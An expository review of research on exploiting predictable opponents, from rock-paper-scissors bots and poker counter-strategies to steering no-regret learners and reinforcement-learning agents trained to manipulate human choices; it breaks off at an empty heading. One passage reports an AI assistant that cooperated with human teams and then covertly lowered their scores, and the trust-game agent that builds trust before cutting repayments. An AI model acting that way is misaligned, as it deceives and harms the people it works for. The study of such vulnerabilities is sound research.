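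Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, tested the last explanation using a language-model agent as a stand-in for people. The agent proposes and tests hypotheses about its opponent. Without help, it succeeded and failed against the fixed bots in much the same way as people. When the researchers described the bots' strategies to it in words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the right hypothesis. People may have the same difficulty, but testing this would require giving them the descriptions too.

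### Training and professional practice

The students in these experiments had no training, and an older study suggests that training helps. As Brockbank and Vul describe it, Neuringer in 1986 asked people to produce random sequences of two options and repeatedly gave them feedback on statistical measures, such as how often they alternated. Eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. This shows that people can unlearn the usual bias towards switching with feedback, but the study leaves open whether they would be harder to predict without it, or on a measure they had never seen. Neuringer's participants also had no opponent to watch while they chose.

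Brockbank and Vul cite Walker and Wooders's study of Wimbledon and a 2003 study of penalty kicks by Palacios-Huerta as evidence that professional athletes, who have opponents and years of practice, can produce highly randomised sequences. This overstates the tennis result, because the Wimbledon players switched direction more often than they would have in a random sequence. Gauriot and colleagues found less dependence between serves among higher-ranked men. Practice could explain this, but so could selection, if players who are harder to predict win more matches and rise in the rankings.

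Even professionals who randomise well in their own sport may not do so in other games. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2010) tested whether professionals use equilibrium strategies in laboratory games. A tennis player has practised hiding the direction of a serve, but there is no obvious reason why that should help with an unfamiliar game on a screen.

### From the laboratory to products

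Brockbank and Vul suggest that their results may also apply to automated decisions outside games. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant which parts of his behaviour led to the decision, so that he can change them. This helps only if the pattern is simple enough for him to act on, and Brockbank and Vul do not claim to know how simple it must be.

Users of products that learn from them usually have less information than the students did. The students knew they were in a contest, knew the rules and saw the score after every round. Someone using a video service may not know that it is predicting her behaviour, and she seldom sees what the service gains from doing so. The students needed feedback to beat the simplest bots, because a player has no reason to change a choice until she sees that it has stopped working. Their wins are therefore a poor guide to how users will fare. Their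 losses are more informative, because if motivated people with full feedback can't break a habit that spans nine situations, users with less feedback probably can't break a similar one unaided.

Many habits that matter in products are much simpler than that. The commuter with the audio app could describe her habit in a sentence, but she has no score showing what she loses to the sponsored show. She may also want to keep the habit, because it saves her effort whenever the app queues the right programme.

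Telling people that an algorithm is adapting to them may not be enough to make them break their patterns. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi warned 76 students of this before they played a two-action game against two programs, one more sophisticated than the other. The equilibrium strategy used the action with the highest possible payoff most often in one role and least often in the other, so players in the second role had to resist that action most of the time. Only players in the first role adjusted their choices to the program they faced. When people played each other, only 15% of those in the second role earned more than their opponents. Users may face a similar difficulty when their most tempting option also makes them predictable.

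Users also have more time and more options than the students, who had ten seconds to choose each move and could respond to a bot only with another move. A user can take a week to think about a habit, ask a friend, change the settings or stop using the product.

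## How a prediction becomes a gain, and what it risks

An agent that acts on a prediction can become predictable itself, as the simplest rock-paper-scissors bots did. Its designers therefore have to decide how far it should depart from equilibrium play to exploit an opponent's habit.

### The price of a best response

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against him, the agent's three moves earn on average

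- rock: 1/4 − 1/4 = 0
- paper: 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4
- scissors: 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4

The best response is to play paper every time. If the model is wrong, or if the player notices and changes to scissors, the agent loses every round. It can protect itself by mixing in some rock:

| Agent's strategy | Average against this player | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
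| rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| always paper | 1/4 | −1 |

The mixture keeps two thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. Rock earns nothing from this player's habit, but it beats scissors, which beats paper. Other hedges can earn much less at the same risk. An agent that played paper a third of the time and otherwise chose among the three moves with equal odds would also lose at most 1/3, but it would earn only 1/12 from the habit, half as much as the mixture.

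### Allowing for a wrong model

In a small game, a designer can find good mixtures by hand. For larger games, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed the restricted Nash response, which is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game. Before each round of this game, chance decides whether the player must follow the agent's model of him, which happens with probability *p*, or may play as he likes. The agent is not told the outcome. Setting *p* to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

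When the player is free, he does the agent as much damage as he can. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value of the game is zero, the agent therefore maximises

*p* × (earnings against the model) − (1 − *p*) × (worst-case loss)

For the three strategies in the table, this comes to

- each move 1/3: 0
- rock 1/3, paper 2/3: *p*/6 − (1 − *p*)/3
- always paper: *p*/4 − (1 − *p*)

The mixture rises above zero when *p* passes 2/3, and always playing paper overtakes the mixture when *p* passes 8/9. No other strategy does better than the best of these three at any value of *p*.

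Both thresholds follow from what the player can do in his free rounds. In the model, he shows rock in half of the restricted rounds, so rock comes up in at least *p*/2 of all rounds. If *p*/2 is no more than a third, he can use his free rounds to bring each move to exactly a third of all rounds. The habit then disappears from his overall play, and the agent has nothing to exploit. When *p* is above 8/9, he has so few free rounds that paper remains the agent's best move even if he shows scissors in all of them.

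An agent that gives its model a 60% chance of being right will therefore ignore the model completely. This is very cautious, because the calculation treats any player who departs from the model as an ideal adversary, when a real player may just be making some other mistake.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. If such a strategy existed, it would also score higher in the modified game, and the agent's choice would not have been an equilibrium. Each value of *p* therefore gives the most profitable strategy for some level of risk, and a designer can adjust *p* to choose among them.

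An agent can also change how much it exploits its opponent during play. Li and Huang describe a poker agent that adds the player's actions to a running count after each hand and works through a list of values of *p*, starting at zero. It exploits more as its confidence in its model of the player grows, within a set limit on its own exploitability.

### What hedging was worth in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with about 6 billion states. To model a poker program, they let it play, typically for 5 million hands, against a trivial opponent that called or raised with equal probability. They then counted what the program did in each situation of the smaller game and computed a best response to those frequencies. They built best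 responses to seven programs and played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

Winnings are measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The table shows results for strategies aimed at A60, a program so weak that an opponent can win more than 2,000 from it.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result | Average over eight opponents |
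|---|---|---|---|
| best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| near-equilibrium program | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response won heavily against its target but lost heavily to every other program. The six best responses to other programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557, although A60 is a poor player. Playing a best response to the wrong opponent can therefore be worse than playing with no knowledge of the opponent.

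The researchers chose *p* so that each restricted response had an exploitability close to 100. The restricted response to A60 gave up nearly three quarters of the win against its target, and in return it never lost by more than 45. However, only four of the seven restricted responses had a higher average than the near-equilibrium program's 56.

Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, 31 less than the best response built for S1239 won. With restricted responses, the difference was 6. A best response depends on small details of the model, but a restricted response exploits only weaknesses large enough to be worth the risk, and similar players tend to share those.

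A last test used opponents that the researchers had not modelled. An adaptive program chose among four counter-strategies according to its results in matches of 1,000 hands. When the counter-strategies were restricted responses, it won more from two independently developed competition programs than the near-equilibrium program did. With best responses, it did badly against the same two programs. This test is the closest to ordinary use, since an agent seldom has a model of the exact opponent it will meet.

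An agent also seldom has 5 million hands of data. Johanson and colleagues found that 1 million could be enough for a reasonable response, but no person will play even that many against one machine. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* addresses how to exploit past play when the information is incomplete or inaccurate.

### Risking only what the player has given away

A restricted Nash response may lose to a player who doesn't fit the model. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed a stricter standard for repeated games, under which an agent may risk only what the player's mistakes have already given it. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the aim as exploiting an opponent while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

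A simple way to do this is to keep a budget that starts at zero. In each round, the agent picks a strategy whose worst-case average loss is no larger than the budget. After the round, it calculates what that strategy earns on average against the move the player actually made, and adds the result to the budget. The budget therefore equals the agent's total expected earnings so far. Since no round can reduce the budget by more than it contains, this total never falls below zero, whatever the player does.

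Suppose the agent is playing each move a third of the time, at no risk, when the half-rock player is too slow and forfeits a round. The agent now has a budget of 1. It can play at least three rounds of rock 1/3 and paper 2/3, since each loses at most 1/3 on average. The budget grows by 2/3 whenever the player plays rock in those rounds and shrinks by 1/3 whenever he plays paper or scissors. If his habit is real, the budget grows by 1/6 a round on average, and the agent can go on exploiting him for longer. If he has changed, the budget runs out and the agent returns to equilibrium play, having lost only the point it gained from the forfeit.

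The budget has to count average earnings because actual winnings include luck. For example, an agent might play at random in the first round and, if it wins, risk the point by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this plan will play scissors after losing the first round. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, but then always loses the point in the second. It loses the first round another third of the time and draws the rest, so it averages −1/3 over the two rounds.

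The agent could not have begun to exploit its opponent safely without the forfeit. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns zero on average against any of the three, so the agent's budget would have stayed at zero however obvious the opponent's habit became. Safe exploitation needs a game in which players can make mistakes that lose money even to an equilibrium strategy. Poker allows many such mistakes, including folding a hand that is certain to win.

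Nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy for the largest versions of poker, so an agent cannot guarantee the exact value of the game even before it starts exploiting. Jeary and Turrini replace that value with the worst-case payoff of whatever approximate strategy the agent has. This guarantee is lower, but the agent can keep it. The agent also doesn't see the cards of a player who folds, which makes mistakes hard to measure. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a fixed limit instead of a growing budget. The agent starts from a strategy with a known worst case, and everything it plays, including hands played just to gather information, may lower that worst case by no more than a set amount.

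### A tournament of 43 programs

In the early 2000s Darse Billings ran two competitions for bots that play rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds. He told entrants in advance that the field would include some deliberately weak bots, so playing at random was safe but could not win. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 of these bots in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They scored each program on two measures: its average lead against the 43 bots, and the largest average lead that any of those bots achieves against it.

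| Program | Average lead over 1,000 rounds | Largest lead against it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| reinforcement learning agent trained against the bots | 258 | 11 |
| agent using Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| random play | 0 | 9 |
| always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

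Random play is not really exploitable, and its score of 9 is mostly measurement noise. Phasenbott won nearly as much as the leaders but was far easier to exploit. The two competition winners had high winnings and very small losses, so exploiting opponents in this field carried less risk than the simple example suggests.

Iocaine Powder achieved this by keeping several predictions at once, based on overall frequencies and on matching recent history of six different lengths against earlier play. From each prediction it derives six strategies. One beats the predicted move, and others beat the move an opponent would make after foreseeing that reply, or the reply to that. The program then plays whichever strategy would have scored best so far. Its options also include random guessing, which it can fall back on when an opponent predicts the others. Greenberg extends the same design with better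 history matching.

The last column understates the risk because it covers only the opponents in the tournament. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms to beat each bot, the average lead against a bot rose from 316 to 420. A small loss in this tournament is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a proven limit on losses.

The learning agents did best when they had trained against flawed opponents. Basic reinforcement learning agents that trained only against copies of themselves never averaged a lead of more than 18, because they had little chance to learn to recognise mistakes. None of the agents in the 2023 tests surpassed both competition winners.

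### When the player is learning too

Most of the 43 bots adjust to their opponent, and so do people. A player who learns may have no steady pattern in his moves, but he keeps using the same rule to adjust them. An agent that knows the rule can predict him, often better than it could predict someone who plays from instinct.

Suppose a learner plays matching pennies and wins if the coins match. He always plays the best response to how often his opponent has shown heads and tails, and he shows heads when the counts are tied. The agent is now his opponent and wins if the coins differ.

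| Round | Agent's earlier heads and tails | Learner shows | Agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads |

The learner loses every round. The agent simply alternates, which keeps its totals as even as possible at every point. The learner's totals don't help him because the agent chooses each move to make them misleading. Breaking ties at random would only halve his losses.

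Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every rule that determines a learner's choices from the history without randomness has this fault. An opponent who knows the rule can arrange for every choice to be wrong. The learner then does much worse than if he had played the best single action in every round, and this shortfall is called his regret. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

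Exponential weights is a standard way to achieve this. The learner tracks what each action would have earned in total so far and gives it a weight of *e* raised to the power η × total, where η is a small number that sets how fast he reacts. He then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. For a game of *T* rounds with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, a limit on his regret takes a few steps to derive:

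1. Both totals start at zero, so both weights start at 1 and their sum is 2.
2. Each round multiplies the sum of the weights by the average of *e*^(η × payoff), taken over the learner's own probabilities. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, puts this factor at no more than *e*^(η*m* + η²/2), where *m* is the learner's average payoff in that round.
3. After *T* rounds, the sum is therefore at most 2*e*^(η*L* + η²*T*/2), where *L* is the learner's total expected payoff.
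4. The sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which is *e*^(η*B*) if that action would have earned *B* in total.
5. Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives *B* − *L* ≤ (ln 2)/η + η*T*/2.
6. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln 2 / *T*), and it then equals √(2*T* ln 2).

Over 10,000 rounds this comes to about 118, or 0.012 a round. In matching pennies, whatever heads would have earned in total, tails would have earned the opposite, so the better of the two never finishes below zero. The learner therefore loses at most about 0.012 a round on average, even to an opponent who knows exactly how he learns. (Hartline proves a looser bound for the same kind of algorithm, which works out at 0.033 here.)

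The learner is protected because it reacts slowly. With η set for 10,000 rounds, it shows heads 56% of the time once the opponent has shown 10 more heads than tails, and 91% of the time once the difference reaches 100. The alternating agent keeps the difference to at most 1, so the agent wins only about 0.006 a round. Against a player who shows heads 60% of the time, the difference grows steadily, and the learner wins at least 0.188 a round over the whole game.

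The guarantee is much weaker in short games, where the same formula allows a loss of 0.12 a round over 100 rounds. It also compares the learner only with fixed actions, which earn nothing in the long run against the 60% switcher. A learner who also wins nothing from that player therefore has no regret, even though remembering the previous round would have won 0.2 a round.

### When the payoffs are not opposed

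In a zero-sum game, a learner that limits its own losses also limits its opponent's winnings. When the payoffs don't add up to a constant, a learner can have no regret and still learn in a way that gives its opponent a large gain.

The benchmark for that profit is the Stackelberg value. This is the most that one side, the leader, can average by publicly committing to a strategy, which may be a mixed one, when the other side plays the best response to it. For example, a shop that posts a fixed price is a leader, and its Stackelberg value is what the best fixed price would bring in.

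Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that a leader can get at least about this much from any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader only has to keep playing its chosen strategy until the learner settles on the best response. Whether the leader can get more depends on the learner. Many common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best average payoff so far. Exponential weights, which was hard to beat at matching pennies, is one of them.

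The following game is theirs, with 0.1 in place of a quantity they let shrink towards zero. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Top between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner prefers Right, but the leader loses 2 whenever Top meets Right, so it breaks even at best. If the leader plays Top more often than that, the learner chooses Left and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

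The leader now plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

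The leader earns nothing in the first half, but its play makes Mid do very badly for the learner. Although Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, its poor record keeps the learner playing Right for all 500 rounds, and the leader earns 2 a round. The leader averages 0.9 a round over the whole game, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. A learner using exponential weights would switch more gradually, which would reduce the leader's gain, but the plan would still work in a long game.

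The leader's 500 rounds of Top are the simplest form of steering. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's totals as a state that the leader changes through its actions. Their paper left open how to compute the best sequence of actions.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned him more, so his regret is 0. He would also have averaged 0 if the leader had split its play evenly between Top and Bottom and he had answered with Right. He has lost nothing by either standard, even though Mid would have earned him 1 in each of the last 450 rounds.

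### No swap regret

A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, covers this case. A learner has no swap regret if, for each action, he could not have done noticeably better by switching to one other action in every round where he played it. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have gained him 450 points. A learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate account for each action, covering only the rounds where he plays it. When he moves to Right, Right's account starts empty, so Mid's poor record from the first half doesn't count. As Hartline explains, Mid looks attractive almost immediately, and the leader's plan fails.

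Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. They prove the same for any no-regret learner with only two actions. With two actions, the regret for exchanging them everywhere is the sum of the regrets for always playing one and for always playing the other, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. The trick in the example therefore works only against a learner with at least three actions.

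Designers can get this protection from a known construction that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, but it can be slow to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the action that is bad for the leader is only slightly better for the learner, by 0.01, say. A learner whose average regret is still 0.005 may be choosing the other action half the time, and the leader then earns 0.5 a round above its Stackelberg value of 0. In games with hidden information or several moves, the protection requires stronger conditions than no swap regret.

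In 2018 Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who repeatedly sells to a buyer whose bids come from a mean-based algorithm. Hartline recounts that the seller can extract the buyer's full surplus, meaning everything the goods are worth to the buyer beyond their cost. This is more than the seller could make as a monopolist charging the best fixed price.

### What the leader has to know

The leader in the example knew the learner's payoffs. A leader that doesn't know them has to experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the leader's best commitment takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game, if the learner uses a certain mean-based algorithm. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history, so to see its reply to a new action, the leader has to play that action long enough to outweigh everything before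 it. The history therefore grows by a constant factor with every test. The stronger guarantee of no swap regret protects the learner against manipulation, but it also makes the learner reveal its replies much sooner, so the leader can find the best commitment efficiently in the same games.

A model of the learner can replace much of this experimenting. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study a leader who receives machine-learned advice, either a simulator of the learner or a prediction of the learner's payoffs. They measure the advice's error as the difference between what the leader could earn against the real learner with the best commitment and what it earns with the commitment that would be best if the advice were true. In a large class of games, a good enough simulator keeps the number of interactions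 needed from growing exponentially, even counting those with the simulator.

The advice may also be wrong, and the leader then faces the same difficulty as the poker programs. Handina and colleagues prove that, in general, a leader cannot guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when predicted payoffs are roughly accurate and no regret when they are inaccurate. It can make the weaker guarantee of doing no worse than in some of the outcomes that two no-regret learners might reach together. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, make the trade-off adjustable, much as the restricted Nash response does for zero-sum games. Their agent considers its confidence in the prediction and a safety margin that reflects how much risk it will tolerate.

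### Misleading one's own agent

Sellers and advertisers on large online marketplaces already leave many of their decisions to learning algorithms. An advertiser typically enters what a click is worth to her, and a program then bids for her in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that she can sometimes do better by entering a false value, even though the program is designed to get the best result it can for the value she enters.

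In one of their examples, two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm reports its costs to its own agent, and the two agents play repeatedly until they settle at the equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (true) | 1/2 (true) | 1/36 | 1/36 |
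| 3/8 | 1/2 (true) | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its costs, its agent produces too much for the true costs, which by itself would reduce the firm's profit. But the rival's agent learns to cut its own output in response, and firm 1 earns an eighth more than if it had been honest. The false report in effect makes firm 1 a leader by exploiting the fact that the other agent always adapts. The rival can misreport too, however. If each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 2/5, and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest.

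In another of their examples, false reports by both users leave both better off. Whether misreporting helps also depends on the rules of the market. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, an ordinary bidder has every reason to bid her true value. But Kolumbus and Nisan found in a companion study that users of learning agents gain by misreporting in these auctions, and prefer to report truthfully in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

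The agents in these examples do not model how their rivals will learn, so their users have to account for it. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) builds this into the agent. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to raise its payoff as if the other side's strategy stayed fixed. A LOLA agent first estimates the other side's next adjustment and accounts for its own influence on that adjustment.

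The two firms show the difference. With true costs, firm 1's profit is *q*₁(1/2 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the firms' outputs. At the equilibrium, where both outputs equal 1/6, a small change in *q*₁ makes no difference to this profit, so an ordinary learner keeps its output the same. Now suppose that firm 2 learns by moving its output in the direction that raises its own profit, at a rate η. Each extra unit that firm 1 produces then lowers firm 2's next adjustment by η units, and each unit that firm 2 cuts is worth *q*₁ = 1/6 to firm 1. A LOLA agent running firm 1 therefore expects to gain η/6 for each extra unit, so it produces more. This calculation leads it to the same aggressive position that the user reached by lying about her costs. If both agents reason this way, both overproduce and earn less. To make the calculation, firm 1's agent needs an opponent model that covers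 both how its rival learns and what it currently does.

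## How an agent learns to steer a person's choices

A LOLA agent can calculate its influence on a rival because it has a formula for how the rival learns. Nobody has such a formula for people, so an agent that steers a person has to learn from data how people react. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed a general method for training such agents and tested it on volunteers in three tasks.

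### Training against a simulated person

In these experiments, an agent decides what a person sees after each choice, whereas an ordinary learning experiment uses fixed rules. The agent works within limits that rule out trivial solutions, and it earns a reward when the person does what the researchers want. Anything the person sees may affect all their later choices, so the agent has to plan over the whole session. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and favouring those that bring more reward in the long run.

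This takes far more practice than people could provide. Training for the two-choice task ran for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the researchers repeated it with 18 different settings. They therefore used a simulated person:

1. They recorded people doing the task under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent network, a kind of model that Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had found to predict choices better than standard models of learning. Training reduces the sum of −ln *p* over all the recorded choices, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.
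2. They froze the network's weights and had it play the person's part, choosing at random with the probabilities it predicted. Its hidden state still changed from round to round, so the simulated person could learn during a session. The agent had access to this hidden state and learned what to do in each situation.
3. They ran the trained agent on new people. The person now made the choices, and the network only kept track of them. After each choice, it updated its hidden state, which the agent used as a summary of what the person had learned so far.

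### Rewards that nobody sees

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the two-choice task. In the version that Dezfouli and colleagues used, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and after each choice sees either a smiling face, worth 1 cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the agent decides whether each square will pay. It tries to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

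The person sees only the result for the square she chooses. A reward on the other square counts towards its 25 even if she never learns of it, and the researchers call this "burning" the reward. An invented game of six rounds, with three rewards for each square, shows how it works:

| Round | Target pays | Other square pays | Person chooses | Person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | target | reward |
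| 2 | yes | no | target | reward |
| 3 | no | yes | target | nothing |
| 4 | no | yes | target | nothing |
| 5 | no | no | other | nothing |
| 6 | yes | yes | target | reward |

She has found three rewards in five tries on the target and none in her one try on the other square, so the target looks better to her, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The agent has to place each reward before she chooses, so steering her depends on predicting her choices well.

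The researchers trained the simulated person on records of 484 people and ran the agent on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. They then examined simulated sessions to see how the agent did this. In one, the agent began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the agent rewarded it only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference, and used up rewards on the other square while the simulated person wasn't choosing it. When the simulated person switched to the other square, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often.

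In another session, the simulated person tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and finding no reward. So the agent put a reward on the other square right after each failed try, when she was unlikely to choose it again.

A hand-written algorithm has done equally well. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm, which was the best entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition on this task. It led 262 people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The algorithm relies on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It rewards every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and interrupts the pattern whenever the person tries the other option. It also uses up rewards by placing them on the other option when the target is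 due to give one.

Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that schedules built from quantitative models were the most effective in the competition, which seems to contradict this result. Both accounts could be right if his covers only the schedules that competitors fixed in advance, which the organisers wrote up separately. Either way, the trained agent had no clear advantage over a good psychological idea on this task. Its method is useful because it doesn't need such an idea, and the same three steps also worked on two quite different tasks.

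### Causing mistakes and building trust

One of these tasks tests self-control. A person sees 350 shapes, one after another, and has to press the space bar for 90% of them and hold back for the rest. The agent could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about the person's responses, so it had to find an order that would cause mistakes in people generally.

The 139 people who faced the agent made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The agent placed more of the hold-back shapes near the end, where people in the original data had made more mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more cautious. The effect is small but notable for an agent that couldn't see whom it was steering. Both averages exclude people who made 32 or more errors, so they describe the more careful participants.

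The remaining task is a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and may send some or all of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. The agent played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers built the simulated investor from the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that returned random amounts. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

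Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to earn as much as possible in a game with several rounds. In each round, an investor sends the agent money, the amount is tripled, and the agent chooses how much to return. Returning money reduces its earnings now but can lead the investor to send more later. For example, if an investor sends 4 units, the agent receives 12. If it returns 9 and she sends 12 in the next round, it receives 36. The trained agent made large repayments early on, even to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When it played with 209 new people, it earned significantly more than an agent that repaid random amounts.

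Another agent was trained to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor sends 10 of her 20 units, returning a third of the tripled sum leaves both sides with 20. If she sends all 20, returning half leaves both with 30. But if she sends fewer than 5, she ends the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing, so this agent, too, can equalize earnings only if people invest enough. Like the profit-seeking agent, it began with large repayments when investments were low. Later, it kept its repayments in proportion to what people invested. With 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayment or the profit-seeking agent.

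The same method can therefore steer people towards an outcome that is good for them. An investor who receives a generous repayment in the first few rounds also can't tell from that alone which kind of agent she is dealing with.

### When the simulated person is wrong

All three tasks had low stakes. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and received 40 cents for taking part. In the two-choice and trust tasks, they could earn another cent for each smiling face or unit. People might think harder about choices when they could lose more money. The tasks were also narrow, with a handful of possible actions and an agent that controlled what followed each one.

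The method also depends on how closely the simulated person resembles real people. In the two-choice task, the simulated person chose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people, so the agent's effect was about a quarter smaller on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test.

Another possible cause is that the network learned from ordinary sessions, while the agent creates unusual ones. The network's predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the data don't cover, and an agent that searches for whatever works on the network may exploit these errors instead of people's weaknesses. The researchers kept their networks small to reduce this problem. They also suggested, but did not try, repeatedly retraining the network on records of people facing the agent, much as Godara and colleagues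 did with their sequences.

Before turning to people, the researchers had tried out the method on Q-learning. This simple algorithm keeps an estimate of each option's value, moves it part of the way towards each new result and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. They later ran each of the two agents against the learner that the other had trained on, which shows how well an agent does when its model of the learner is clearly wrong. The table shows how often each agent's opponent chose the target in simulation:

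| Agent trained on | Tested on simulated Q-learner | Tested on simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The agents had learned different tactics against the Q-learner and the simulated person. A few rewards in the first half of the session kept the Q-learner preferring the target, as long as the other option gave none. The agent could therefore save most of its rewards for the end, when it had to use up those on the other option. The agent facing the simulated person opened with a run of rewards and took more account of her likely next choice.

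Dan and Loewenstein had found the same weakness in their own simulations. A reward schedule that adapted to a Q-learner's choices led it to choose the target 70% of the time if they had designed the schedule for Q-learning, but only 52% of the time if they had designed it for a different model of learning. The mismatched schedule did worse than a simple rule of putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end, which achieved 55%.

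The choice of model also mattered in an experiment with human teams. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with each team for 10 rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for 15. With 13 teams, the assistant planned its attack using a machine-learned model of how people would respond, and scores fell significantly below the level predicted from the first 10 rounds. With 12 other teams, it used a model based on psychological theory, and the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers scripted the assistant's harmless opening, whereas the agent in the trust game learned to start that way by itself.

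A larger model does not necessarily simulate a person better. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a large model of human choice, on a task with two options that paid 80% and 20% of the time, with the rates swapped halfway through. When Centaur made all the choices itself, it did not behave as people do. In some runs it seemed to switch between the options at random, regardless of what they paid. Predicting single choices accurately is not enough, because a simulated person has to make a whole session's choices without a human record to correct it.

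### Whether the influence wears off

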